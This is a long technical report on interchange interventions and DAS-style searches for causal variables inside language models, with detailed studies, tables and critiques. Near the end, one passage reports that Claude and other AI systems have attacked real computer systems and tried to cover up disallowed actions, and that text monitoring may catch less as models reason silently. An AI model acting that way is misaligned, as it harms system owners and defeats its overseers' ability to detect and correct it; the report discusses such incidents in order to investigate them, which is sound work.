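In a language model, the token that carries a variable may differ between prompts. Researchers often assume that a name's last token carries the facts about it, which isn't always true. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, train a second network to choose the location. It receives a description such as "the country of a city" and can look at the target model's hidden states on both prompts. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it has to:

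1. Pair up tokens from the two prompts, here the end of "Vienna" with "Paris".
2. Produce the directions that carry the country, by reflecting a fixed set of learned directions in a way that depends on the description.
3. Swap the values along those directions, after which the target model should answer "France".

The layer stays fixed, so researchers still have to repeat the search for each layer. On the *RAVEL* benchmark with Llama 3, HyperDAS scored 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS, but used about 2.4 times as much computation per pass through the training data.

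A network this powerful can also score well without locating the variable. For example, it could swap an effective token only when the prompt is about the target attribute. Sun and colleagues prevented this by withholding the base prompt's attribute from the second network. They also penalised the network for blending many tokens, and required one-to-one token pairs in the final test.

One result complicates the comparison with DAS. In the version that scored 84.7%, the network usually read a city's attributes from the last token of the source's name but wrote them to the second-last token of the base's name. If both tokens encoded the variable in the same way, reading and writing should work at the same position. A symmetric version, which treats the two prompts alike, scored 76.9%, barely above multi-task DAS. Most of the drop came from the data on verbs, and the symmetric version did slightly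 better on cities. It seems the better test of a claim about where a variable is encoded, even when its score is lower.

#### Narrowing the search first

PLOT separates the search for a location from the search for directions. It compares the effects of swapping each variable in the high-level model with the effects of swapping each candidate location in the network. In the three-digit adding task from the start of the report, with (1, 2, 3) as the base, swapping in S₁ from (4, 5, 6) raises the output by 6, and swapping it in from (5, 9, 4) raises the output by 11. Swapping in w from the same two inputs raises the output by 3 and 1. A location whose swaps raise the network's output by about 6 and 11 is a good candidate for S₁.

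PLOT collects such patterns over many pairs, using changes in the output probabilities. It then matches variables to locations by optimal transport, a method that pairs up two collections with the smallest total mismatch. It can use the matched locations directly or pass them to DAS. Chang and colleagues tried both options on the multiple-choice task with Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers. DAS over every layer took 510 minutes and scored 89.6%, while DAS guided by PLOT took 25 minutes and scored 87.5%. On a small network that adds binary numbers, both searches scored 99.1%, and the guided one was 3.6 times faster. PLOT could still discard the right location if swapping everything there has a mixture of effects that hides the variable, so a full search is safer when there is time for it.

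#### Curved encodings

All of these searches except the one with autoencoder features use straight directions, so they may fail if a network encodes a variable in a more complicated way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS that replaces the rotation with any learnable, invertible function. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition to improve such methods, describes one entry that added a small neural network to DAS and another that used a more restricted non-linear function. The report also warns that highly expressive functions can find variables almost anywhere. Even ordinary DAS can raise the IIA of an untrained network with a large enough hidden layer, so it makes sense to try a rotation before anything more flexible.

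### Training a network to implement the algorithm

The same loss can train the network instead of the alignment. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called this interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher decides in advance which neurons should hold each variable, swaps their activations between inputs, and trains the network's weights until its outputs match the counterfactual labels. DAS came later and uses the same training objective with the network frozen.

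Their smallest example is another network that outputs true only if both inputs are 1:

- h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
- the output is true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1

The network is right on all four inputs, but its IIA is 81.25% when h₁ is aligned to the first input and h₂ to the second. In the mixed state with h₁ from (1, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1), for example, the high-level model gives true, but the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. Three mixed states fail in this way, and each can be produced by swapping either h₁ or h₂, so 6 of the 32 swaps fail.

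One training step on the state with a sum of 0.95 fixes all of them. It raises the 0.45 and the 0.5 by about 0.05 each, lowers the threshold by the same amount, and slightly increases the output weights. The same mixed state now sums to 1.08, well above the new threshold of 0.95. The network's outputs for the four ordinary inputs are still correct, and its IIA is 100%.

In a deeper network, the gradient flows through both the source run and the base run, so each step trains the earlier layers to encode the variable in the chosen neurons and the later layers to use it from there. If the loss reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the network satisfies the abstraction condition for that variable. A loss of zero isn't necessary, though, since the small network reaches an IIA of 100% while its loss is still positive.

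IIT can also change how a network generalises. In one experiment, each image contained four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training set excluded certain digits from certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 from the top right.

| Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images | IIA on test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
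| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 20.6% |
| Extra images with quadrants exchanged | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT, with swaps between positions | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT, without swaps between positions | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row shows that the improvement came from swaps between positions, which teach the network that a 2 in the top right is the same kind of thing as a 2 in the bottom left. Without them, IIT generalised no better than ordinary training. Exchanging parts of the images themselves gave most of the same benefit, so for accuracy alone the internal swaps were only a modest improvement.

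On a harder task about relations between sentences, BERT reached almost perfect accuracy with either interchange intervention training (IIT) or extra training data. IIT also produced an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of nearly 100% when the chosen neurons were in layer 6 or later, while extra data produced a very low IIA. Only IIT made BERT compute the answer through the chosen variable in the chosen neurons.

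This makes IIT useful for building networks whose algorithm is known in advance, so researchers can test other tools on them. Following InterpBench, an earlier collection of such networks, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the repeated-name task and measured how well different methods ranked the circuit's connections above the rest. The best method, which uses gradients to approximate the effects of swaps, had an AUROC of 0.81. Performing the real swap for each connection seems more exact, but it had an AUROC of only 0.28, worse than the 0.44 from random scores. They suggest that they may have used too few examples for the real swaps, and that testing connections one at a time can miss how they act together.

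## Handling a hypothesis that fits only some inputs

An IIA of 80% can arise in two different ways. Suppose a researcher tests every ordered pair of 1,000 inputs. The hypothesis may be exactly right for 894 of them, while every swap that involves one of the other 106 fails. The researcher then has a correct explanation and needs to find out which inputs it covers. Alternatively, each swap may have an independent 20% chance of failing, whichever inputs it uses, in which case the explanation isn't reliable for any input.

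The two situations differ in the size of the largest set of inputs whose swaps all succeed. In the first, that set has 894 members. In the second, it would have only about 22, because any two inputs pass in both directions only 64% of the time, and a set of 22 inputs contains 231 pairs, all of which must pass.

### A graph of interchangeable inputs

Geiger and colleagues searched for such sets in 2020 and described the method as a graph problem in their 2021 paper:

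1. Make each input a node.
2. Join two inputs with an edge if the swaps between them succeed in both directions.
3. Look for the largest clique, a set of inputs in which every two are joined.

The result of every swap within a clique matches the high-level model, so the high-level model is an abstraction of the network on those inputs. An average such as IIA doesn't guarantee this.

A clique can also form at a location with no effect if all its inputs give the variable the same value. Geiger and colleagues therefore counted a clique only if at least one of its edges came from an output-changing pair. This is a weak requirement, since a clique of 383 inputs has about 73,000 edges.

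### The quantified-inference study

The 2021 study used pairs of sentences with quantifiers, negation and modifiers. The task is to classify whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". In the hardest version of the task, the training set contains only the minimum a simple symbolic model would need to solve the rest.

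BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, reached only 46.3%, despite getting 99.4% on its training data. Training for both networks also included examples labeled with the relation between each pair of matching phrases. Without those examples, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. The extra examples pushed BERT to compute relations between phrases, so it is less surprising to find those relations inside the network.

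Each high-level model covers one node of the task's tree of relations. For a noun phrase node, a simplified base is the pair "some happy baker" and "no baker", which contradict each other. Here the first noun phrase, "happy baker", entails the second, "baker". In the source, "every happy person" and "some happy baker", the second noun phrase entails the first. Moving that relation into the base should give the answer for "some happy person" and "no baker", which is neutral.

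Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran interchange interventions on all 1 million ordered pairs at each candidate location. The table gives the size of the largest clique for each variable as a share of the 1,000 examples.

| Variable | BERT | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object noun phrase | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negation | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjective | 14.1% | 0.9% |
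| Subject quantifier | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| The other nine | 5.5–11.8% | 0.4–2.5% |

The largest BERT clique had 383 examples and came from the fourth layer, at the token for the object's adjective in the first sentence. Swaps between these examples make up only about 15% of the million swaps, so most swaps fall outside the set on which the abstraction is exact. But the LSTM never produced a clique of more than 25 examples, so not every network would meet the criterion.

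The object noun phrase variable depends on four words, an adjective and a noun from each sentence. Geiger and colleagues also tried 22 models that added one word or removed one or two. All gave smaller cliques, from 8.8% to 37.2%. The largest of these, from the model that added the subject noun of the first sentence, was only 11 examples smaller, so the evidence for exactly these four words is weak.

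Probes trained on 12,800 examples were far less specific than swaps and found the noun phrase relation almost everywhere. Subtracting each probe's accuracy on a control task with random labels didn't change this, because the probes scored near chance on that task for phrases of several words.

Researchers have to examine the members of a clique, not just count them, to learn what they have in common. In the 2020 study, Geiger and colleagues found that their largest subset, with 98 examples, used only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (the more specific word in a pair such as "dog" and "mammal"). The algorithm therefore seemed to fit BERT for a particular range of meanings.

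Cliques are also sensitive to noise. If 0.1% of swaps among 1,000 inputs failed at random, the largest clique would have only about 610 members.

### Combining several high-level models

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) consider the clique criterion too rigid for this reason. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, they tolerate some failed swaps and allow different high-level models for different inputs.

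Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They then used DAS to search each layer for seven variables: each number, the sum of each pair, and the total. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, several variables had intermediate scores. Among the partial sums, x + y scored best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has seen x but not z when it processes y. The researchers concluded that a single layer is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

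A combined model assigns each input to one high-level model and leaves the other models' variables empty. For example, it might add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is 4 to 6, and add all three at once when x is larger. The last of these models is trivial because its only variable is the answer.

Because the trivial model always fits, Pîslar and colleagues measure a hypothesis in two ways. Its faithfulness is its IIA, and its strength is the share of inputs that it assigns to non-trivial models. For a chosen level of faithfulness, a greedy search tries to maximise strength:

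1. For each model, give every pair of inputs a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. Starting with the best-connected inputs, add inputs to the model's group as long as the average weight stays above the threshold.
3. Keep the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with those that remain.
4. Assign any leftover inputs to the trivial model.

In an example with eight inputs and an IIA threshold of 0.4, one model covers five inputs with an IIA of 0.45, which is above the threshold. The second model has no successful swaps among the other three, so those inputs stay uncovered and the strength is 5/8, or 62.5%.

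For addition at layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single models at thresholds of 90% to 100%, but not at 80%. The second task was to evaluate logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10 and a threshold of 100%, single models covered at most about half of the inputs. A combination of X and X′ (the value of X after any negation directly in front of it) covered 75%. The best combination that Pîslar and colleagues highlight covered 88%.

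Part of this gain follows from the method, which keeps the largest group and then adds others, so a second model can only increase coverage. The method also scores only swaps within a group, so it doesn't test swaps whose base and source come from different groups.

The logic task also makes high coverage easy to reach. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping X among those inputs should not change the output. An alignment with no effect could therefore cover 50% of the inputs with a perfect score. X′ is true in 16 of the other 32, so a second alignment with no effect could raise the total to 75%. The 88% result is better evidence, because two alignments with no effect could cover only 75% for its variables.

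The same problem affects the 80% threshold. Swapping X should change the output for only a quarter of all pairs, so a swap that has no effect scores 75%. That makes it unsurprising that every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs at 80%. Requiring a good score on the output-changing pairs within each group would make the comparison more convincing.

### Using the failures to revise the hypothesis

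A combined model needs a list of candidates in advance. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, instead use the pattern of successes and failures to work out what the hypothesis is missing. They start with an alignment that has an intermediate IIA, build the graph from inputs that the network answers correctly, and search for large groups, called buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are joined. They then train a classifier to predict a new input's bucket.

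Li and colleagues' clearest example is a GPT-2 small model they trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens in the prompt. The model was right 99.7% of the time. They deliberately started with a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, Y. At one location, DAS found an alignment for Y with an IIA of about 78%.

The graph split the inputs by whether D, defined as "A and B", was true. When D is false, Y is the same as C, so a location that holds only C passes the test for Y. When D is true, Y is always true, so swapping C changes nothing.

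A short calculation supports this diagnosis. Suppose the location holds exactly C. If the base and source have the same value of D, the network's output always matches the hypothesis about Y. If D differs, it matches only when C is true in the source, which is half the time. D is true for a quarter of inputs, so the base and source agree on D in 62.5% of pairs. The expected IIA is therefore 62.5% + 37.5%/2, or about 81%, close to the measured 78%. This shows that a location can score near 80% even if it perfectly encodes a different variable.

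Li and colleagues then replaced the original hypothesis with one that had separate variables for D and C. Using DAS, they found an almost perfect match for D at another location and a partial match at an earlier one, where the graph split the inputs by A. They concluded that the network computes "A and B" and then combines the result with C, rather than using the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

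The second split is weaker evidence than the first. Whenever A is false, D is false too, so swapping D within that group should never change the output, and a location with no effect on the output would pass the test. Separate DAS searches found C and A at the two partially matching locations, which is better evidence.

The method also worked on a pretrained model, Google's Gemma-2 2B. Each prompt listed ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were joined. The well-explained bucket contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the other contained questions about the middle six. Earlier research had already found this pattern by checking each position separately,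 so the result is a useful check on the method.

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS on *RAVEL* to look for where Llama 3.1 8B represents the language spoken in a city. The alignment's IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within each of two groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities. They concluded that the alignment had collapsed the variable into a few coarse language clusters. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so an alignment with no effect would produce the same groups. The high scores within the groups are therefore not evidence that the alignment encodes even English and Spanish.

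Most of these hypotheses have a single variable. Li and colleagues expect large buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact and their errors accumulate.

### Testing the revision on fresh inputs

Selecting inputs because their swaps succeeded inflates the score on those swaps, just as choosing the best location does. Pîslar and colleagues chose and scored their groups on all the inputs. This avoids sampling error, but the explanation may be little more than a list that assigns each of 1,000 inputs to a model. A rule such as "x is at most 3" would be more informative, and a researcher could derive it from half of the inputs and test it on the rest.

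Li and colleagues' classifiers provide a check of this kind. For the questions about ten statements, they compared two ways of selecting well-explained prompts from new data:

| How the classifier selects prompts | IIA among selected prompts | Pairs joined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the relevant statement | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

Both are far above the original 24% of pairs joined, so the boundary isn't just an accident of the first sample. The features predict the boundary more accurately, but the rule based on position is easier to understand and include in a revised high-level model. For the city languages, a classifier predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy, which shows that the model's hidden states distinguish the groups of cities but doesn't test whether the alignment works.

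A stronger test would split the inputs into two disjoint sets before building the graph. The researcher would use the first set to find the pattern, revise the high-level model and settle the alignment, then run new swaps on the second. These should include pairs from different buckets on which the old and revised hypotheses disagree. In the logic task, for example, let the base have D false and C true, and the source have D true and C false. The correct answer is true for both inputs. If the location holds Y, or has no effect, the output should stay true after the swap. If it holds C, the output should become false.

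## Applying the test to language models

Alpaca is a good worked example because Wu and colleagues applied every step of the test to it. Stanford researchers made the model in early 2023 by training a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. It is weak by current standards.

### The price-range task

The prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two amounts and no otherwise. With bounds of $1.30 and $8.55, the correct answer is "Yes" for $3.50 and "No" for $9.50. Wu and colleagues drew the amounts at random from $0.00 to $9.99 and kept the bounds $2.50 to $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes when the gap was smaller or larger. With the gap in this range, Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues had trouble finding even this task, because the models of the time that they tested failed at most of the mathematics, logic and code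 they tried.

They wrote down four high-level models:

| High-level model | Intermediate variables | When the answer is yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | the variable is true and the price is below the upper bound |
| Both boundaries | whether the price is above the lower bound; whether it is below the upper bound | both variables are true |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint of the two bounds | the price is within half the bracket's width of the midpoint |
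| Bracket identity | the two bounds, as one variable | the price lies between them |

All four give the correct answer on every input, so only swaps can distinguish them. The first pair below is Wu and colleagues' example, and in the second the predictions reverse. The correct answer is "No" for both bases and both sources.

| Base | Source | Left boundary | Midpoint distance | Bracket identity |
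| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.50, bounds $2.50–7.50 | $9.50, bounds $3.50–8.50 | Yes | No | No |
| $3.00, bounds $5.00–9.00 | $1.00, bounds $2.00–6.00 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first pair, the source price is above its lower bound. Moving that fact into the base makes the base price of $1.50 count as high enough. Since $1.50 is below $7.50, the answer becomes "Yes". Moving the source's bounds instead leaves $1.50 outside the bracket, so the answer stays "No".

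Wu and colleagues searched for the variables with Boundless DAS, which learns both the directions and how many of them to swap. They searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also searched the token just before the price, where Alpaca can't yet have compared the price with anything. They trained each search on 20,000 examples and scored it on 1,000 new ones. They ran each search from three random starts and reported the best result.

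| High-level model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left boundary | 90% | about 50% |
| Both boundaries | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | 72% | about 60% |

The two boundary models passed. The high-level models never make mistakes and Alpaca does, so its 85% accuracy is about the highest score one could expect, although a swap sometimes raises the score further by replacing a faulty state with a good one. The other two models scored only 10 to 12 points higher than a random rotation.

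The scores were high around layer 10 at a token just after the price, dropped over the next four tokens, and were high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca finishes the comparisons near layer 10 and later copies the results to the token where it produces its answer.

I think the two failures support only narrow conclusions. The prompt gives the bounds before the price, and the search began at the price, so it missed the tokens where Alpaca first processes the bounds. The failure of bracket identity is evidence that no single token from the price onward encodes both bounds, but it doesn't show that Alpaca lacks a representation of them.

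### Does the alignment transfer?

An alignment could fit the training prompts by accident, so Wu and colleagues froze it and changed the task.

| Change | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds of $2.51–5.51, after training on $5.49–8.49 | 95% | 95% |
| One of 20 irrelevant sentences before the prompt | 84% | 83% |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 83% |

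The new bounds are the most informative change. A price of $4.00 is below the lower bound used in training but above the one used in the test, so a direction that represented "more than $5.49" would have failed on such prices. In the last test, the alignment stopped working only near the output, at the final token in the top layers, perhaps because Alpaca turns the result of the comparison into a particular word there.

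These tests also exposed a spurious alignment. In a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. The random model's IIA fell to 0% on every transfer test.

Alpaca's mistakes are harder to interpret. On 1,000 inputs that it got wrong, the best IIA for the model with both boundaries was 71%, compared with 88% on inputs it got right, and the scores were high in mostly the same places. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right output. That's plausible, but it's still a guess because they didn't model the errors.

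### Comparing methods on a benchmark

A single study can't show which search method works best, so Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same models, tasks and input pairs. In its causal-variable track, a researcher submits a location and an alignment map for a named variable, and the benchmark runs the interchange interventions and scores them.

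The track has five tasks: simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, two-digit addition, facts about cities, and the repeated-name task. The models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), though not every model can do every task. The table shows IIA in Llama 3.1 at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

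| Variable | DAS | Mask over neurons | Mask over sparse-autoencoder features | Whole state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the correct option, colour questions | 91% (77%) | 73% (66%) | 65% (58%) | 68% (46%) |
| Position of the correct option, science questions | 84% (74%) | 82% (69%) | 67% (55%) | 72% (47%) |
| Carry in addition | 65% (54%) | 58% (47%) | 55% (38%) | 45% (35%) |
| A city's country | 64% (58%) | 59% (53%) | 57% (50%) | 53% (47%) |
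| A city's continent | 83% (75%) | 80% (68%) | 72% (64%) | 62% (53%) |
| A city's language | 70% (63%) | 64% (58%) | 57% (55%) | 57% (47%) |

DAS does best in every row. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since DAS is the only method that builds its directions using the high-level model. Its advantage ranges from 2 points at the best layer on the science questions to 18 on the colour questions, which have only about 100 training examples.

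Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find meaningful features, so it is more surprising that in Llama the autoencoders' features did worse than plain neurons for all six variables. In Gemma-2 they scored one point higher than neurons for three variables at the best layer and lower for the rest. Overall, masks over principal components did no better than masks over neurons.

Some variables are no use for comparing the methods. For example, the multiple-choice tasks also have a variable for the answer itself, and swapping the whole state at the best layer transfers its value in 99% or 100% of cases, because the last token's state contains the answer by the late layers.

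No method convincingly found the carry, and scores in Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that scores were somewhat higher in Llama because its tokenizer keeps a number like 47 as one token, whereas Gemma-2's splits it into digits. The models may not compute a carry, or they may encode it in a way that linear directions can't capture.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that only one team entered this track of the 2025 competition, compared with three for the circuits track, but that team's non-linear methods improved substantially on the baselines.

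### How a model keeps track of beliefs

The variables in benchmarks are mostly easy to guess, but in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues tested a less obvious hypothesis about Llama-3-70B. In one of their two-character stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains (coffee) or what Bob believes it contains (unknown).

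A simple guess is that the model attaches the word "coffee" to Carla and carries it forward. Prakash and colleagues proposed something closer to a lookup table:

1. The model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance.
2. At each drink's token, it keeps copies of the numbers of the matching character and container.
3. At the end of the question, it finds the drink whose copies match the character and container in the question, and retrieves that drink's number.
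4. It uses the number to look up the word.

An interchange intervention can test whether the last token's state holds the number from step 3 or the answer word itself. The base is the story above, whose answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the source, the characters and containers appear in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so the answer is the first drink, say "tea". The experimenters copy the last token's state from the source to the base. If that state holds the word, the model should output "tea". If it holds the number 1, the model should output "beer", the first drink in the base, which is the right answer to neither question.

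Both predictions held, but at different depths. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer", while swaps after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to look up the word between layers 52 and 56.

A second experiment tested the copies. Swapping the states of the characters and containers should exchange their numbers. But if the model then recomputes everything that follows, the copies at the drinks and in the question change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same. If the experimenters freeze the drinks' states at their original values, the copies no longer match and the model should pick the other drink. It did so for swaps in layers 20 to 34, but only with the drinks frozen. I find this more convincing than the high scores alone, because the hypothesis predicted when a swap would fail to change the answer.

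The stories can also mention that one character sees the other's actions. Swapping the state of that sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did swapping the states of the question after layer 31. Between those ranges, changing the answer required both swaps, which suggests another lookup between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues have only tentative evidence about what this lookup retrieves.

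Each experiment used 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly. Even with 80 successes out of 80, the true failure rate could be nearly 4%, and the stories all follow a few templates. The researchers could repeat only some of the experiments on BigToM, a more varied set of stories. There, the retrieved number appeared in almost the same layers but along different directions. So the model may use the same algorithm on new text even if the alignment changes.

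### One grammatical variable or several?

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", but it comes before the verb and leaves the usual place for an object empty. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. Questions, relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("it was the boy that the man liked") all have this pattern. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether models use a shared variable for seven such constructions.

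"I know who the man liked" can end there, while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to learn a single direction in the Pythia models that controls this difference. Swapping its value from the first sentence into the second should make a full stop more likely than "him". They then applied the same direction to other constructions without retraining it. They measured the change in the odds of the two continuations instead of IIA, so their score shows how strongly a swap shifts the model's prediction, not how often it changes the output.

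Directions learned from some constructions also worked on constructions left out of training. In one-clause sentences, their effects on these new constructions were significantly larger than on two control tasks, at every position in the sentence. One control was the choice between "is" and "are". The other used verbs that do or don't need an object, as in "the man ran" and "the man liked him". This second control has the same choice between a full stop and "him" but no filler, so the smaller effect on it rules out the explanation that the directions simply favour full stops.

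However, "one shared variable" oversimplifies the results. Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person ("who") and the other about a thing ("what"), a distinction that is absent from the usual linguistic accounts. Rare constructions tended to benefit most from directions learned from other constructions, with some exceptions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how models learn these constructions, also treats the representation as shared but with unequal contributions. In two-clause sentences, a direction learned from one-clause sentences lost much of its effect at the first verb and recovered only towards the second.

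The results were similar in models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Boguraev and colleagues built all the sentences from templates because the method needs matched pairs, which are hard to find in natural text.

### Predicting when a model will be right

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that what a system computes is best studied together with how it generalises. If so, a variable located in a model should help predict what the model does on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including a version of the price-range task.

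Suppose the model has always seen prices in dollars and now gets one in lira. We want to know whether its answer is right without checking the answer itself. Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. On familiar inputs, use DAS to find where the model encodes the variable.
2. Take the unfamiliar input as the source, and swap its value for the variable into several familiar base inputs that the model answers correctly.
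3. For each swap, work out the output that the high-level model predicts, given the value implied by the unfamiliar input or by the model's answer to it.
4. Use the share of swaps that match as the score. A high score predicts a correct answer.

If the model is still using its normal algorithm, the state it produces should work normally in other inputs. If the lira sign disrupts the comparison, the state should fail in those inputs too.

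Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe they trained to recognise correct answers from the last token's hidden state. The table below shows AUROCs, for which guessing gives 0.5. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price range, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
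| Repeated name, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. It had no such advantage on familiar inputs, such as the ordinary price-range task, where it scored 0.91 and the probe scored 0.96. The probe seems to rely partly on correlations that no longer hold when the prompt changes.

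The gain was small on the exam questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra. The high-level model for these questions describes only the multiple-choice format, so it leaves out most of the possible sources of error. The method is also slower than reading off the language model's confidence, because every prediction takes several runs with swapped activations.

Alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some early-layer states had almost perfect IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model easily computes the variables aligned with these states whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest using prediction as a second criterion when two alignments have similar IIAs, which seems sensible because it tests something IIA does not.

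### Limits at scale

Researchers have to name the variables before a search can start. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only the algorithms they thought of, and for the exam questions, nobody had a good algorithm to test. The belief study found an algorithm that few people would have guessed, but it built on earlier work that had already found order numbers in language models.

Most of the tasks are also short and follow a template. With Alpaca, this was mainly because the model couldn't do anything harder. Now it is mainly because a swap needs a base and a source that line up token by token, or at least role by role, and a counterfactual label for each pair. Prakash and colleagues had to build their own dataset because the existing ones lacked suitable pairs.

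Computing time grows with every choice the researcher leaves open. One search took Wu and colleagues about an hour and a half on one A100 graphics processor, and all their experiments took about two weeks on 16 of these processors. At the same rate, searching all 32 layers at each token of an 80-token prompt, with three random starts, would take about 11,500 processor-hours for each high-level model. Evaluation can take longer than training. For each model size, Boguraev and colleagues spent about 12 hours training their directions and 250 hours testing them.

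Each search also takes more computation in larger models. In Bloom, which has 176 billion parameters, a full rotation matrix for one token would have about 205 million entries, 12 times as many as in Alpaca. Rotating ten of Alpaca's token states together would require a matrix with over 1.6 billion entries, too many for a single A100 GPU. Swapping a whole hidden state avoids this problem because it needs no training.

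This difference limits what researchers know about large models. The largest model in any of these studies is Llama-3.1-405B, on which Prakash and colleagues repeated their belief experiments. They lacked the computing power to search for directions in it, so they swapped only whole states. The results match those from the 70-billion-parameter model but locate the variables less precisely. Most of the other evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The leading companies don't release their best models' weights, so outside researchers can't run these tests on those models.

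Some of those companies have also become less interested in explaining a model's mechanisms completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

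One reason to examine a model's internal computation is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their text may catch less. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decision.

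A swap could help with a question like that because it needs only one named variable, not a full account of the model. Getting enough pairs would be difficult, though, because an incident is a single long transcript, and an investigator would have to construct many variants that differ in the suspected cause and little else.

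## Checking sufficiency, necessity and completeness

If such a swap changed the model's decision, it would show that the swapped state can drive the decision. Other states might be able to drive it too, and a fix that edits only one of them could leave the behaviour in place. A single IIA score doesn't show whether other states can, because it combines three questions that need separate experiments. Suppose the alignment matches a variable V to one part of a layer.

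- Sufficiency: can that part produce the predicted change? The experimenter swaps it and leaves the rest of the layer at its base values.
- Necessity: can the change happen without that part? The experimenter picks a base and a source that differ only in V, holds the part at its base value and swaps the rest of the layer. If the part is necessary, the output doesn't change.
- Completeness: is everything that the researcher considers irrelevant really inert? The experimenter overwrites those parts with values from unrelated inputs, using a different input for each part, and checks that the output still matches the high-level model.

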